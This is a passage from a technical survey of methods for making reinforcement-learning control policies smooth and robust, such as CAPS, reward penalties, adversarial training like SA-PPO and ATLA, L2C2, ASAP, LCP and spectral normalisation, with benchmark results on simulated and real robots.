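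Kwak and Hwang compared the two temporal terms without any spatial term, using PPO. On Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, the smoothness score fell from 1.709 to 0.371 with the CAPS term and to 0.241 with the Grad-CAPS term, while the return hardly changed. On Walker, a two-legged robot, the Grad-CAPS term also gave the smoother policy and kept the return at the baseline's level. The Walker result is uncertain, however, because Grad-CAPS had a return of 1,967 in the paper's main benchmark, against 2,654 for plain PPO.

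The ranking also depends on the training algorithm. When Ahn and colleagues reran both methods on Hopper and Walker, CAPS produced smoother policies with PPO, while Grad-CAPS produced smoother ones with SAC. Grad-CAPS needs three successive states for each calculation, so the replay buffer in algorithms such as SAC has to be modified.

### Penalising action changes through the reward

A more common approach is to subtract a penalty such as w‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖² from the reward at each step. The difficulty is choosing w. Xie and colleagues tried three values on a simulated human character that imitated recorded movements. They measured the share of the action signal's energy above 10 Hz, which is roughly the limit of human motor control:

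| Weight w | Walking | Backflip | Table-tennis footwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.8% | 26.6% | 27.1% |
| 0.01 | 9.2% | 11.8% | 13.6% |
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 1.5% | Did not learn | 0.5% |

A weight of 1 gave the smoothest walking and footwork but prevented the character from learning the backflip. With a weight of 0.1, the character learned a smooth backflip, though more slowly, and the walk kept over half of its high-frequency energy.

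Christmann and colleagues warn that an agent may do very little if the penalty's weight is too large. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward penalties increased oscillation when rewards were sparse, meaning that they arrived only occasionally, such as on completing a task.

Jiang and colleagues compared reward penalties directly with the loss-based methods. They trained a simulated 80 kg humanoid to follow recorded human movements and tested it on movements it had not seen. The action rate is the average squared change between successive actions.

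| Smoothing method | Success, ordinary movements | Success, harder movements | Action rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalties | 98.2% | 91.8% | 0.54 |
| None | 99.5% | 95.3% | 1.46 |
| CAPS temporal term | 98.8% | 93.3% | 0.85 |
| Grad-CAPS | 99.0% | 93.4% | 0.56 |

Policies trained with Grad-CAPS were almost as smooth as those trained with reward penalties and succeeded more often, particularly on the harder movements. The comparison somewhat overstates the drawbacks of penalising action changes in the reward, because the reward version also penalised effort, such as high torque. Removing those effort penalties may account for part of the higher success rate.

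Neither loss-based method removed a slow sway from some of the humanoid's movements, even when Jiang and colleagues increased the coefficients. A slow sway involves only small changes from one step to the next, so it adds little to either penalty. It also has little effect on the smoothness score, which gives little weight to low frequencies.

Reward penalties remain popular partly because they need no change to the training algorithm. They can also cover quantities such as torque and joint acceleration that depend on the simulator as well as the policy. Because a penalty is part of the return, it can discourage an action that would force abrupt corrections later, whereas CAPS compares actions at states that the agent has already visited.

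These penalties can work well when carefully designed. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) compares a humanoid trained with a penalty on action changes to one trained with an additional penalty on changes in those changes, the second difference that Grad-CAPS also uses. The additional penalty improved every measure of smoothness in both the upper and the lower body. The simpler version earned the highest return for tracking the requested velocity, but it exceeded the smoothness limits on 5–8% of time steps. Because both versions penalise the body as a whole, training can also produce a policy that moves one part of the body jerkily if this improves its return.

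### Filtering the output

An engineer can also leave the policy as it is and smooth its commands before they reach the motors. A low-pass filter does this by letting slow changes through and damping fast ones, but it also changes how the machine responds to the policy.

In the tracking problem, for example, suppose that a filter outputs the average of its own previous output and the policy's new action. The error starts at 1, the filter's previous output is 0, and the policy is a = s, which is ideal without a filter. The filter outputs 0.5, which reduces the error to 0.5, and then 0.5 again, which reduces it to 0. The policy's action is now correctly 0, but the filter still outputs 0.25, so the agent overshoots and then oscillates around the target.

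Mysore and colleagues observed this kind of failure when they added filters to a trained network on their tracking problem. They had tuned the filters to work well with a PID controller. Two of them caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control.

If an agent is trained with the filter in place, the effect of its action depends on the filter's previous output, which the agent cannot see. This breaks the Markov assumption that the current state and action are enough to predict what happens next, which reinforcement learning normally relies on. In preliminary tests by Mysore and colleagues, agents trained this way sometimes failed to learn at all. Adding past states to the observation solves the problem in principle but makes the policy's task more complex. The researchers got this to work on simple tasks but not on the drone.

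Christmann and colleagues add that the policy's raw outputs can oscillate even more when they pass through a filter, because the filter hides the consequences of the oscillation. Xie and colleagues object that filtering slows a character's response to pushes and can impair fast movements.

Even so, filters are common in robotics and often effective. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) describes a two-legged robot trained with smoothing rewards and a filter that damps frequencies above 4 Hz. Without the filter, the robot still learned to jump on the spot, but jitter lowered its final return. Heavier smoothing rewards could have compensated, but the robot might then have learned to stand still instead of jumping. The filter cannot fully replace the smoothing rewards because it acts only on the policy's commands, and the robot's body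 can still oscillate when its joints move fast.

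## Smoothing against local and worst-case perturbations

The spatial term in CAPS compares the policy's action in a recorded state with its action in a noisy copy of that state. Noise is convenient, but it mostly misses the directions in which a policy is most sensitive, and a noise width that suits one task may be far too large for another. Some later methods search for the neighbouring state that changes the action most, while others choose it based on how far the state has just moved or which states the environment could have produced.

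### Average and worst directions

For a policy that outputs a distribution over actions, KL divergence is a natural measure of how much a perturbation d of the state s changes its behaviour. The divergence is zero when d is zero and can never be negative, so its slope at that point is also zero. For small d, the first term that matters is therefore quadratic:

KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|s + d)) ≈ ½ dᵀF(s)d

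F(s) = average of g gᵀ over the policy's actions, where g = ∇ₛ log π(a|s)

The matrix F(s) is the Fisher information of the action distribution with respect to the state. If the policy is Gaussian with a fixed covariance C, then F = JᵀC⁻¹J, where J is the Jacobian of the mean action. F is therefore a squared Jacobian, weighted inversely by the variance of the policy's actions.

The eigenvalues of F give the sensitivity along a set of perpendicular directions. Among perturbations of length ε, the worst lies in the direction with the largest eigenvalue, e_max, and produces a divergence of ½ε²e_max. A perturbation in a random direction produces an average divergence of ½ε² times the average eigenvalue.

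Suppose the drone with weights of 3 and 4 draws its thrust with a standard deviation of 1. The eigenvalues of F are then 25 and 0. With ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation gives a divergence of 0.125, and a random one gives 0.0625 on average. The gap widens with more inputs, because F has no more non-zero eigenvalues than the action has components. The simulated walker Ant has 111 inputs and eight action components, so the average eigenvalue is at most about 7% of the largest.

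For a policy with a single action component, the average and the largest eigenvalue are proportional, and a larger penalty coefficient makes up the difference. With several components, a random perturbation spreads the pressure over every sensitive direction, whereas a worst-case one concentrates it on the most sensitive. A search can also find a steep step in the network a short distance from s, which random samples rarely hit and the quadratic formula does not capture. (Gradient penalties, the subject of the next section, act on F at s itself.)

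### Searching for the worst neighbour: SR²L

Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, built a worst-case search into training. Their main aim was faster learning. Physical systems usually change smoothly, so similar states should need similar actions, and a penalty on jagged policies leaves the algorithm fewer policies to search through. Their method, SR²L, uses the regulariser

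average over s of max D(π(·|s), π(·|s̃)), for s̃ within ε of s

where D is the Jeffreys divergence, the mean of the KL divergences in the two directions. For a bell-curve policy of fixed width σ, it is proportional to the squared distance between the two mean actions divided by σ². Each round of training has an inner maximisation and an outer minimisation:

1. Run the current policy, record the states it visits and estimate the advantage of each action.
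2. For each recorded state, choose a small random perturbation δ. Starting from δ = 0 would not work, because the divergence has no slope there.
3. Move δ in the direction that increases the divergence fastest. If this takes it further than ε from the state, move it back to the edge of the allowed region. Repeat this step ten times.
4. Hold the perturbed states fixed and update the network weights to reduce the task loss plus λ times the divergence.

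Shen and colleagues applied the method to DDPG and to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO, and trained ten policies per task. On all four simulated robots, TRPO reached a higher average return with the penalty than without it. The researchers then disturbed the observations of trained policies on two robots, Swimmer and Half-Cheetah, using either random noise or the same ten-step search. Returns fell as the disturbance grew, but more slowly for policies trained with the penalty.

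These comparisons are somewhat biased towards SR²L. The researchers tuned ε and λ for the penalised agents but left the baselines at their standard settings. The adversarial test also repeats the search used in training for the perturbation that changes the action most, which may not be the one that reduces reward the most.

### The state-adversarial decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defined the worst case in terms of reward. In its state-adversarial Markov decision process, an adversary replaces each state s that the agent observes with another state from an allowed set B(s). The agent acts on the false state, but the environment continues from the true one. Similarly, a car with a wrong GPS reading steers by that reading but moves from its true position.

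Repeated updates like those for ordinary value functions converge on a fixed policy's return under the strongest adversary. Finding the best policy against such an adversary is harder. Zhang and colleagues constructed an example with three states that the adversary can make look like one another. The policy that is best without an adversary earns nothing under attack, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected because it ignores its observations. They proved that a random policy can outperform every deterministic one, and that sometimes no policy is best in every state.

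They therefore put a limit on the harm to any given policy:

max over s of [V(s) − V_adv(s)] ≤ α × max over s and ŝ ∈ B(s) of TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] R_max

V is the expected return from s without an adversary, V_adv is the expected return from s with the strongest adversary, and R_max is the largest absolute value of a one-step reward. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. It is at most √(KL/2), so by the expansion above it is at most about ½ε√e_max for small perturbations of length ε.

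This result motivates penalising the divergence but guarantees little in practice. When γ is 0.99, α is 19,802 times R_max, while no policy can lose more than 200 times R_max in total. The bound is therefore informative only if the total variation distance stays below about 1% in every state.

For PPO, the regulariser is

½ Σₛ max over ŝ ∈ B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

where μ is the mean action and C its covariance. Apart from a constant, this is the SR²L penalty for a bell-curve policy. The set B(s) is a box that limits the change in each input separately. One version of the method, SA-PPO, searches the box by gradient ascent with added random noise. Another uses convex relaxation, which calculates an upper limit on how far the action can move anywhere in the box. Training then lowers that limit, so it cannot overlook a bad neighbour, although the limit may be higher than the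 true maximum.

Zhang and colleagues attacked the trained agents in five ways and reported the lowest return. On a simulated humanoid, the attacks cut plain PPO's return from 5,271 to 884, but cut that of SA-PPO with the noisy search only from 6,624 to 6,074. The gain was smaller on Hopper, where SA-PPO raised the return under attack from 733 to 1,403. Training on attacked observations without a penalty worked badly. With attacks on half of the training steps, the Hopper agent earned only 174, even when it was not attacked afterwards. In Pong, changing each pixel's brightness by at most 1/255 took an ordinary DQN agent from the maximum score of 21 to the minimum of −21. An agent trained with a version of the penalty for discrete actions still scored 21.

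### Stronger attacks and later defences

These returns were measured under the best attacks available at the time, so a stronger attack could lower them. A year later, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained an attacker by reinforcement learning in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. They held the agent fixed, treated it as part of the attacker's environment, and gave the attacker the negative of the agent's reward. On Ant, the learned attacker reduced SA-PPO's return to 2,511, compared with 3,412 under the strongest earlier attack.

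They also showed that smoothness alone is not enough. In a small grid world where the agent follows a stored table of the best moves, with no neural network, an attacker can repeatedly send the agent into traps by shifting its apparent position by one cell. The fault lies in the plan rather than in a lack of smoothness, and a policy that remembers past observations avoids this failure almost entirely.

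Their training method, ATLA, therefore alternates between updating the agent and updating a learned attacker. The table shows the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return under six types of attack.

| Task | PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 → 636 | 3,705 → 1,076 | 3,487 → 1,224 | 3,291 → 1,772 |
| Walker | 4,472 → 1,086 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 3,920 → 3,219 | 3,842 → 3,239 |
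| Ant | 5,687 → −872 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 5,612 → 716 | 5,359 → 3,765 |
| Half-Cheetah | 7,117 → −660 | 3,632 → 3,028 | 5,766 → 2,485 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

Combining the penalty with the learned attacker gave the most robust policies on all four tasks, though only barely on Walker. On Ant, which has many inputs, the penalty improved robustness far more than the learned attacker did. On Hopper, however, raising the penalty coefficient could not replace the attacker. At the largest value tested, the return without an attack dropped to 1,436.

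Even a learned attack depends on how well the attacker learns, so a high score under attack may mean only that the attacker was weak. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that a PPO agent trained for robustness on Walker had a return of 4,323 without an attack and 4,101 under an attacker trained with PPO, but only 293 under the same type of attacker trained with SAC.

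*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) divides the defences that followed into regularisation-based and attack-driven methods. PA-ATLA, an attack-driven method, simplifies the attacker's task by having it choose a harmful action instead of a perturbation for each input. On Ant, this means choosing eight numbers rather than 111.

More recent theoretical results are also more encouraging. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) consider only perturbations that leave the best action unchanged. Under that restriction, a policy that is optimal without an attacker is also optimal against the strongest one, so robustness need not reduce return. But training often fails to find this policy. In their Ant experiments, PPO trained directly against the strongest attacker had a return of 1,709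 without an attack, compared with 5,381 for plain PPO. In a small example, about a third of starting policies became stuck at a poor solution created by the attacker.

Their remedy is to weaken the attacker during training. The attacker chooses the perturbation with the largest KL divergence instead of the one that reduces return the most, and the agent learns from the rewards it earns under that perturbation. They justify this choice with a bound in terms of F. If an attacker takes small gradient steps and the divergence is small, the agent loses at least an amount proportional to the divergence, and this minimum shrinks as e_max grows.

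They trained 17 agents each with this method, BAR-PPO, and with SA-PPO, and reported the median. On Walker, the lowest return under six attacks was 336 for PPO, 997 for SA-PPO and 2,699 for BAR-PPO. SA-PPO also improved on PPO's lowest return in the other three tasks, so SA-PPO's 2020 penalty still helps under newer attacks, though less than first reported.

Defences against false observations may help with other disturbances too. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that ATLA with the state-adversarial penalty did best among the methods they tested, whether they disturbed the observations or the actions. SAC trained with randomly varied physics did best under changed dynamics and delayed actions. When they combined several disturbances, the ATLA agent kept less than half of its normal score.

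### A neighbourhood sized by the last step: L2C2

A worst-case search needs a radius, and the right radius varies with the task and the state. Kobayashi (2022), in *L2C2*, derives it from the agent's own movement. If the state has just changed from s to s′, the comparison state is

s̃ = s + (s′ − s) × u

with a separate random u between −1 and 1 for each input. The comparison state therefore lies in a box centred on s, with s′ at one corner. The box is wide when the robot moves quickly and narrow when it moves slowly. An input that did not change during the step has the same value in s̃ as in s, so the penalty does not test the policy's sensitivity to it.

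L2C2 penalises divergence between the two policies more heavily near s than at the edge of the box. This still lets the policy change substantially over a longer path. In theory, the penalty should use the largest ratio of action change to distance within the box. Kobayashi averaged over random samples instead, because an adversarial search would require more computation during training.

In four simulated tasks with noisy observations, L2C2 raised the average return from 1,562 to 2,092 on Hopper and slightly on the other three. CAPS did much worse, with a return of 762 on Hopper. Its actions hardly changed from one step to the next, which suggests that the coefficients, taken from its published code, were too large for this set-up. L2C2 smoothed actions only modestly. It reduced the average action change from 0.635 to 0.531 on Ant but increased it on Hopper.

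Kwak and Hwang also found that L2C2 did little to smooth actions. With PPO on Hopper, L2C2 lowered the smoothness score (lower is smoother) from 1.709 to 1.344, while CAPS lowered it to 0.281. With SAC, L2C2 made actions smoother on only one of six tasks.

### Three faults and their repairs: L2C2-v2

Kobayashi and Yamanaka traced the weak smoothing to three faults in the implementation.

The first is L2C2's distance measure, which takes the largest |u| among the inputs as the distance from s to s̃. With many inputs, at least one |u| is almost always close to 1. With 100 inputs, half of all samples have a distance above 0.993, so nearly every sample counts as far away and receives close to the minimum weight. The repair is to raise the distance to a power η that grows with the number of inputs. In the experiments, where the maximum weight is 100 times the minimum, η is about 90 for 100 inputs.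 This lowers the median distance to 0.54, and the weights vary as intended.

The second fault is that the original divergence, the squared Hellinger distance, cannot exceed 1. For two bell curves of width σ whose centres are m apart, it equals 1 − exp(−m²/8σ²). When m is 10σ, this is so close to 1 that its slope is practically zero, and training gets no signal to bring the two policies together. The penalty therefore stops working where the policy is least smooth. KL divergence, m²/2σ² in this case, keeps growing. The repaired version estimates it from sampled actions as

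ln(p/q) + q/p − 1

where p and q are the probabilities of the sampled action at s̃ and at s. The extra terms average to zero but prevent any single estimate from being negative, which the third repair requires.

Averaging over the batch is the third fault. Lipschitz continuity concerns the worst case, but an average gives as much weight to states where the policy is already smooth. L2C2-v2 replaces it with

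T ln Σ exp(wᵢℓᵢ/T)

where wᵢℓᵢ is the weighted divergence for sample i and T is the batch average. In a batch with penalties of 1, 1, 1 and 5, T is 2, and the last sample receives 71% of the total gradient weight instead of 25%. This focuses training on the worst of the sampled neighbours without the cost of searching for a worse one.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested the new version on a double pendulum, Hopper and a 15-segment Swimmer, with two algorithms and 20 training runs each. It made the actions smoother in all six combinations of task and algorithm and raised the return in five. Adding any single repair to the original made no significant difference, but removing one from the new version clearly weakened it. The new distance measure contributed the least. In a sensitivity test on Ant, larger coefficients gave smoother actions but lower returns, which is the usual trade-off.

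They suggest that the original method's good early results came indirectly from a second penalty that smoothed the critic. Kobayashi's own 2022 test does not support this, because removing the critic penalty from L2C2 left the action changes nearly the same, and made them smaller on Hopper.

The robot experiment used policies trained in simulation to make a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, follow velocity commands. All the policies kept the usual smoothness terms in the reward. On the real robot, the researchers ran a fixed sequence of six commands ten times. The L2C2-v2 policy tracked the commands about as accurately as the ordinary policy while using lower joint speeds, lower torques and less energy, and the robot's feet landed more softly. Its tracking was worse than the ordinary policy's partway through training, so the penalty may slow learning.

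In a harder sequence with no pauses and double the sideways speed, the robot fell over under the ordinary policy but stayed upright under the L2C2-v2 policy. This was a video demonstration rather than a measured comparison.

### Aligning actions with a prediction: ASAP

Perturbing states with noise or within a box creates artificial states, some of which the robot may never encounter. Kwak and Hwang avoid this with ASAP (Action Smoothing by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States). They treat two states as similar if both could have followed the same previous state. If the environment's noise is bounded and has a limited effect on the next state, all the states that can follow a given state and action lie within a limited distance of one another.

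The training data usually contain only one successor for each state, so the agent cannot compare several directly. ASAP instead adds a second output to the policy network. This predictor, π_P, receives the previous state and learns to predict the policy's next action. Two losses connect them:

L_S = ‖π(s_t) − π_P(s_{t−1})‖², which adjusts only the policy

L_P = ‖π_P(s_{t−1}) − π(s_t)‖², which adjusts only the predictor

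The best prediction under squared error is the average, so the first loss pulls each action towards the average of the actions that could have followed. It heavily penalises a sharp reaction to an unpredictable disturbance but barely penalises a steady turn, which is predictable. The loss also does not cover changes that never occur in training. For example, if the drone's lamp never goes out in training, ASAP does not test how the drone would react to the dark.

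The full method adds the temporal term from Grad-CAPS. With PPO, it had the lowest smoothness score, or tied for it, in five of six simulated tasks, and reduced the score by 43% on average. Much of this came from the temporal term. To isolate the spatial part, Kwak and Hwang kept the temporal term fixed and compared different spatial terms on Walker:

| Spatial term | Return | Smoothness score (lower is smoother) |
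|---|---|---|
| None | 2,659 | 0.541 |
| CAPS | 2,303 | 0.467 |
| L2C2 | 2,500 | 0.519 |
| ASAP | 3,128 | 0.345 |

ASAP's spatial term also produced the smoothest policy on Hopper, but there it lowered the return from 2,963 to 2,691. The returns varied by about 1,000 on both tasks, so the smoothness results are more reliable than the differences in return.

In a more realistic simulator, ASAP reduced a robot arm's average distance from its target from 0.90 to 0.62 cm. On a cube-lifting task, the average return was almost unchanged, but its standard deviation rose from 15 to 32. Kwak and Hwang attribute this to training runs in which the penalty restricted exploration and the arm did not learn the task properly. They also warn that strong noise widens the range of possible next states, which can make the penalty less effective. They compared ASAP with the original L2C2, so their results do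 not show whether it is better than the repaired version.

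## Bounding the gradient of the policy

CAPS, SR²L and similar methods compare the policy's actions in two states, so each needs a rule for choosing the second state. A gradient penalty needs only the recorded state, because it differentiates the policy there and penalises the slope. Engineers can also limit the slope by designing the network so that no setting of the weights can exceed the limit.

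### Lipschitz-constrained policies

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, noticed that smoothness rewards reduce a policy's gradient as a side effect, and decided to penalise the gradient directly. Their method, LCP, adds this term to the loss:

λ × average of ‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖²

The average runs over states and actions from the agent's recent experience. The gradient measures how much the log-probability of the chosen action would change if the observation changed slightly.

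Despite its name, LCP does not guarantee any particular Lipschitz constant. Chen and colleagues start from a hard limit on the gradient for every state and action. A Gaussian policy that depends on its observations cannot meet this limit, because the gradient grows without bound as actions move away from the mean. They therefore replace the maximum with an average over samples, and then replace the constraint with a penalty that has a hand-set coefficient and no longer includes the limit. This penalty lowers the typical slope in the states the agent visits, but gives no guarantee about other states.

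For a bell-curve policy, the penalty has a simple form. Suppose the policy has mean action μ(s) and the same fixed standard deviation σ for every action component. The log-probability is then −‖a − μ(s)‖²/2σ² plus a constant, and its gradient is

∇ₛ log π(a|s) = Jᵀ(a − μ(s))/σ²

where J is the Jacobian of the mean action. A sampled action equals μ(s) + σξ, where the components of ξ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The gradient is therefore Jᵀξ/σ. When we average its squared length, the products of different components of ξ vanish and their squares average to 1, which leaves

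expected penalty = ‖J‖²_F / σ²

The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J. (The expected penalty is also the sum of the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix F.)

If the Frobenius norm is 2, the expected penalty is 4/0.25 = 16 when σ is 0.5, but only 4 when σ is 1. More action noise lowers the penalty without making the mean action smoother. If training also adjusts σ, it can reduce the penalty by increasing σ, which does not help a robot that executes the mean action. If σ is fixed during training, choosing a value twice as large weakens the penalty as much as dividing λ by four, so a coefficient that works at one noise level may be far too weak or too strong at another.

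### LCP on humanoid robots

Chen and colleagues trained simulated humanoids with PPO to walk while following steering commands. They measured action jitter as the third derivative of the action with respect to time.

| Smoothing method | Action jitter | Energy use | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.19 | 42.68 | 28.87 |
| Low-pass filter | 7.86 | 32.83 | 24.98 |
| Smoothness rewards | 5.74 | 25.92 | 26.56 |
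| LCP, λ = 0.002 | 3.21 | 24.57 | 26.03 |

LCP reduced jitter by 92% and return by 10%. The difference in return between LCP and policies trained with smoothness rewards was well within the spread between training runs, and LCP replaced several reward weights with one coefficient.

That coefficient still has to be chosen carefully. At 0.001 the jitter was 3.69, and Chen and colleagues warn that policies at this setting can develop jerky behaviour that is dangerous on a real robot. At 0.01 the jitter fell to 0.17, largely because the robot moved much less, with an average joint speed about a fifth of its value without smoothing. The return also fell, to 16.11.

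The researchers also tried applying the penalty to the current observation alone, leaving out the history of past observations that their policy receives. Jitter rose from 3.21 to 7.16, because the policy could still react sharply to changes in the history. A penalty on one input has limited effect if another input carries much the same information.

With λ at 0.002 throughout, LCP policies walked on four real humanoids: two Fourier models, a Unitree H1 and the 0.85-metre Berkeley Humanoid. Action jitter stayed between 1.11 and 1.66 on smooth, soft and rough ground. These tests show that LCP transfers to hardware, but not whether it transfers better than other smoothing methods, which Chen and colleagues did not run on the real robots. They tested only basic walking. *DAMP* (2026) adds the same penalty to PPO for another humanoid controller.

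### Penalising the whole Jacobian

LCP measures the Jacobian in one random direction, ξ, per recorded action. Xie and colleagues object that covering every direction this way takes many samples. Their action Jacobian penalty is ‖J‖²_F itself, which they compute by automatic differentiation. Because this penalty does not contain σ, training cannot lower it by adding noise.

The table compares the two penalties on the simulated character whose reward penalties appeared earlier. It gives the share of the action signal's energy above 10 Hz, and a lower share means smoother actions. The last row uses the Linear Policy Net, described below.

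| Policy | Walking | Backflip | Table-tennis footwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.8% | 26.6% | 27.1% |
| LCP | 9.5% | 33.5% | 21.0% |
| Action Jacobian penalty, ordinary network | 2.1% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Action Jacobian penalty, Linear Policy Net | 0.9% | 8.7% | 1.3% |

LCP had almost no effect here, but the comparison was probably unfair to it. Xie and colleagues give its penalty as ‖Jᵀ(a − μ)‖², without dividing by σ⁴, and used the same coefficient for both methods. Their σ was 0.1, so this penalty averages 0.01‖J‖²_F. If their code follows the formula, LCP penalised sensitivity one hundredth as strongly as the other method.

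Sampling too few directions is a less convincing explanation. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) also uses random directions to estimate the Frobenius norm of image classifiers' Jacobians, and gives the error as about 1/√(nB), for n directions per example and B nearly independent examples. Xie and colleagues collected 2,500 samples per training iteration, which would make the error about 2% with one direction per sample. Training the image classifiers with one direction per example took only 1.3 times the usual computation.

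Calculating the full Jacobian takes longer. With an ordinary network, each PPO iteration took about 1.5 times as long, and training needed almost twice as many iterations, so total training time roughly tripled.

The Linear Policy Net avoids most of this cost. Its network receives only the reference motion that the character should imitate, and outputs a matrix K_t and a vector k_t. The action is then

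a_t = K_t s_t + k_t + â_t

where s_t is the character's state and â_t contains the joint angles of the reference motion. K_t does not depend on s_t, so it is the Jacobian with respect to the state. The program can penalise its entries without differentiating the network with respect to its inputs. This design learned fastest on all three motions.

It also takes little compute to run. For a fixed motion, engineers can calculate the matrices in advance, so the robot does only one matrix multiplication per step. Xie and colleagues did this on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, switching matrices 15 times a second and updating the joint targets 30 times a second. An earlier controller for the same robot ran a neural network 50 times a second.

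The restriction to linear feedback did surprisingly little harm. The policy could still walk when each matrix was approximated with only 14 of its 28 independent directions. But the backflip was rougher than with an ordinary network, and Xie and colleagues suspect that it needs sharper corrections than a linear rule can provide. The penalty also doesn't limit how much k_t changes between steps, so a policy with a small Jacobian can still change its action abruptly over time. The current design also needs a reference motion to follow.

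### Spectral normalisation

Training with a gradient penalty requires differentiating a derivative, which takes extra memory. Spectral normalisation limits sensitivity without calculating the policy's gradient with respect to its inputs. It divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector, so the resulting matrix cannot lengthen any vector. Common activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have slopes of at most 1, so a network of such layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The designer can multiply by a scale factor to allow a larger constant.

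*TACO* (2025), a method for acrobatic drone flight, limits the Lipschitz constant of every layer to the same value k. A network of L layers then has a Lipschitz constant of at most k^L, multiplied by the scaling of its inputs and outputs. With four layers and a k of 1.5, for example, the layers contribute a factor of about 5 to this bound.

Unlike the LCP penalty, this limit holds for every possible observation, including ones that never occur in training. However, the product of the layer limits can be far above the true Lipschitz constant. For example, suppose the first layer of a two-layer network without activation functions multiplies one input by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. The network returns its inputs unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of the layer limits is 10 × 10 = 100. With five such pairs of layers, the product is 10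 billion and the true constant is still 1. Multiplying the limits amounts to assuming that each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most.

Activation functions can widen the gap further. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training*, give the example

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y)

Since y is never negative, z is always zero, so the true constant is 0, but the product of the layer limits is a million. In the cited experiments on larger networks, the product was too high by factors ranging from 100 to more than 10²⁰.

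A loose limit makes the policy flatter than the designer intended. Normalising the first example divides each layer by 10, so the network returns a hundredth of its input, although the limit permits a Lipschitz constant of 1. To reach that constant, the network has to learn layers that stretch all the important directions about equally.

*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) compares two ways of limiting the Lipschitz constant of policies that play Pong. Spectral normalisation never produced a winning policy with a limit of 20 or less. It did at higher limits, but learned very slowly. Sandwich layers worked better. They give a tighter bound because their construction accounts for how weights and activation functions interact. A Sandwich policy with a limit of 10 kept winning under noise and attacks that made an ordinary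 network lose.

In their pendulum test, a Sandwich policy with a limit of 4 performed almost as well as an unrestricted network, with a return of −157 against −153. It could also still balance the pendulum when observations were delayed by a tenth of a second, which the unrestricted policy could not. A limit of 3 was too low and harmed performance without the delay, because the best policy for this task reverses its torque abruptly at certain angles, which a very smooth network cannot reproduce.

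Kuang and colleagues tighten the limit by adding the product to the training loss, which pushes each layer towards stretching all directions equally. With layers they designed for this purpose, they trained a handwritten-digit classifier to 98% accuracy and showed that its Lipschitz constant lies between 5.5 and 6. They did not test the approach in reinforcement learning.

Plain spectral normalisation did better on a humanoid than in Pong. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha et al., 2025) compares it with the LCP gradient penalty on the humanoid TOCABI. The two methods performed comparably in simulation and on the real robot, but spectral normalisation reduced graphics memory use by 36%, from 18.98 GB to 12.08 GB, which leaves room to simulate more robots in parallel. Together with the Pong results, this suggests that the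 loose bound given by the product of the layers' spectral norms is tolerable when the designer can set a generous limit.

### LipsNet and LipsNet++

A network can also rescale its final output according to the whole network's sensitivity, which avoids multiplying the limits of individual layers. *Gradient Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* introduced this for image-generating systems, dividing a network's output by the length of its gradient. *LipsNet* (Song, Duan and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to policies with several action components and added an adjustable constant, K. The drone's thrust of 3x₁ + 4x₂ has a gradient of length 5, so the rescaled thrust is K(3x₁ + 4x₂)/5, whose gradient has length K.

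K can vary between states. *Robust Locomotion Policy with Adaptive Lipschitz Constraint for Legged Robots* uses a second network to adjust K during walking, so that the policy can react sharply in some states and gently in others. The drawback of LipsNet is that the robot's computer has to calculate the Jacobian every time it chooses an action, which causes the kind of delay that Kobayashi and Yamanaka object to.

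Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LipsNet++*, moved this cost to training. They start from the observation that the action can change no faster than the policy's sensitivity multiplied by the rate at which the observation changes. A jittery action may therefore come from a steep policy or from a noisy sensor, and LipsNet++ has a separate layer for each cause:

- The filter layer takes a short history of observations, splits it into frequencies with a Fourier transform, multiplies each frequency by a learned weight and transforms the result back. A penalty on the weights encourages the layer to suppress frequencies that do not help the task.
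- The controller layer is an ordinary network. During training, a penalty on the norm of its Jacobian keeps it smooth.

At run time, the robot has to store recent observations and compute the Fourier transforms, but not the Jacobian. In exchange, LipsNet++ no longer has the explicit limit and, like LCP, encourages a low Lipschitz constant without guaranteeing one.

The filter also differs from low-pass filters placed after a policy because it acts on the observations instead of the motor commands and is trained by reinforcement learning together with the controller. Tests of the network used a small physical vehicle that followed a path around an obstacle. In one run with strong artificial sensor noise, the vehicle crashed under an ordinary network but completed the task under LipsNet++.

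### A budget for each direction of action

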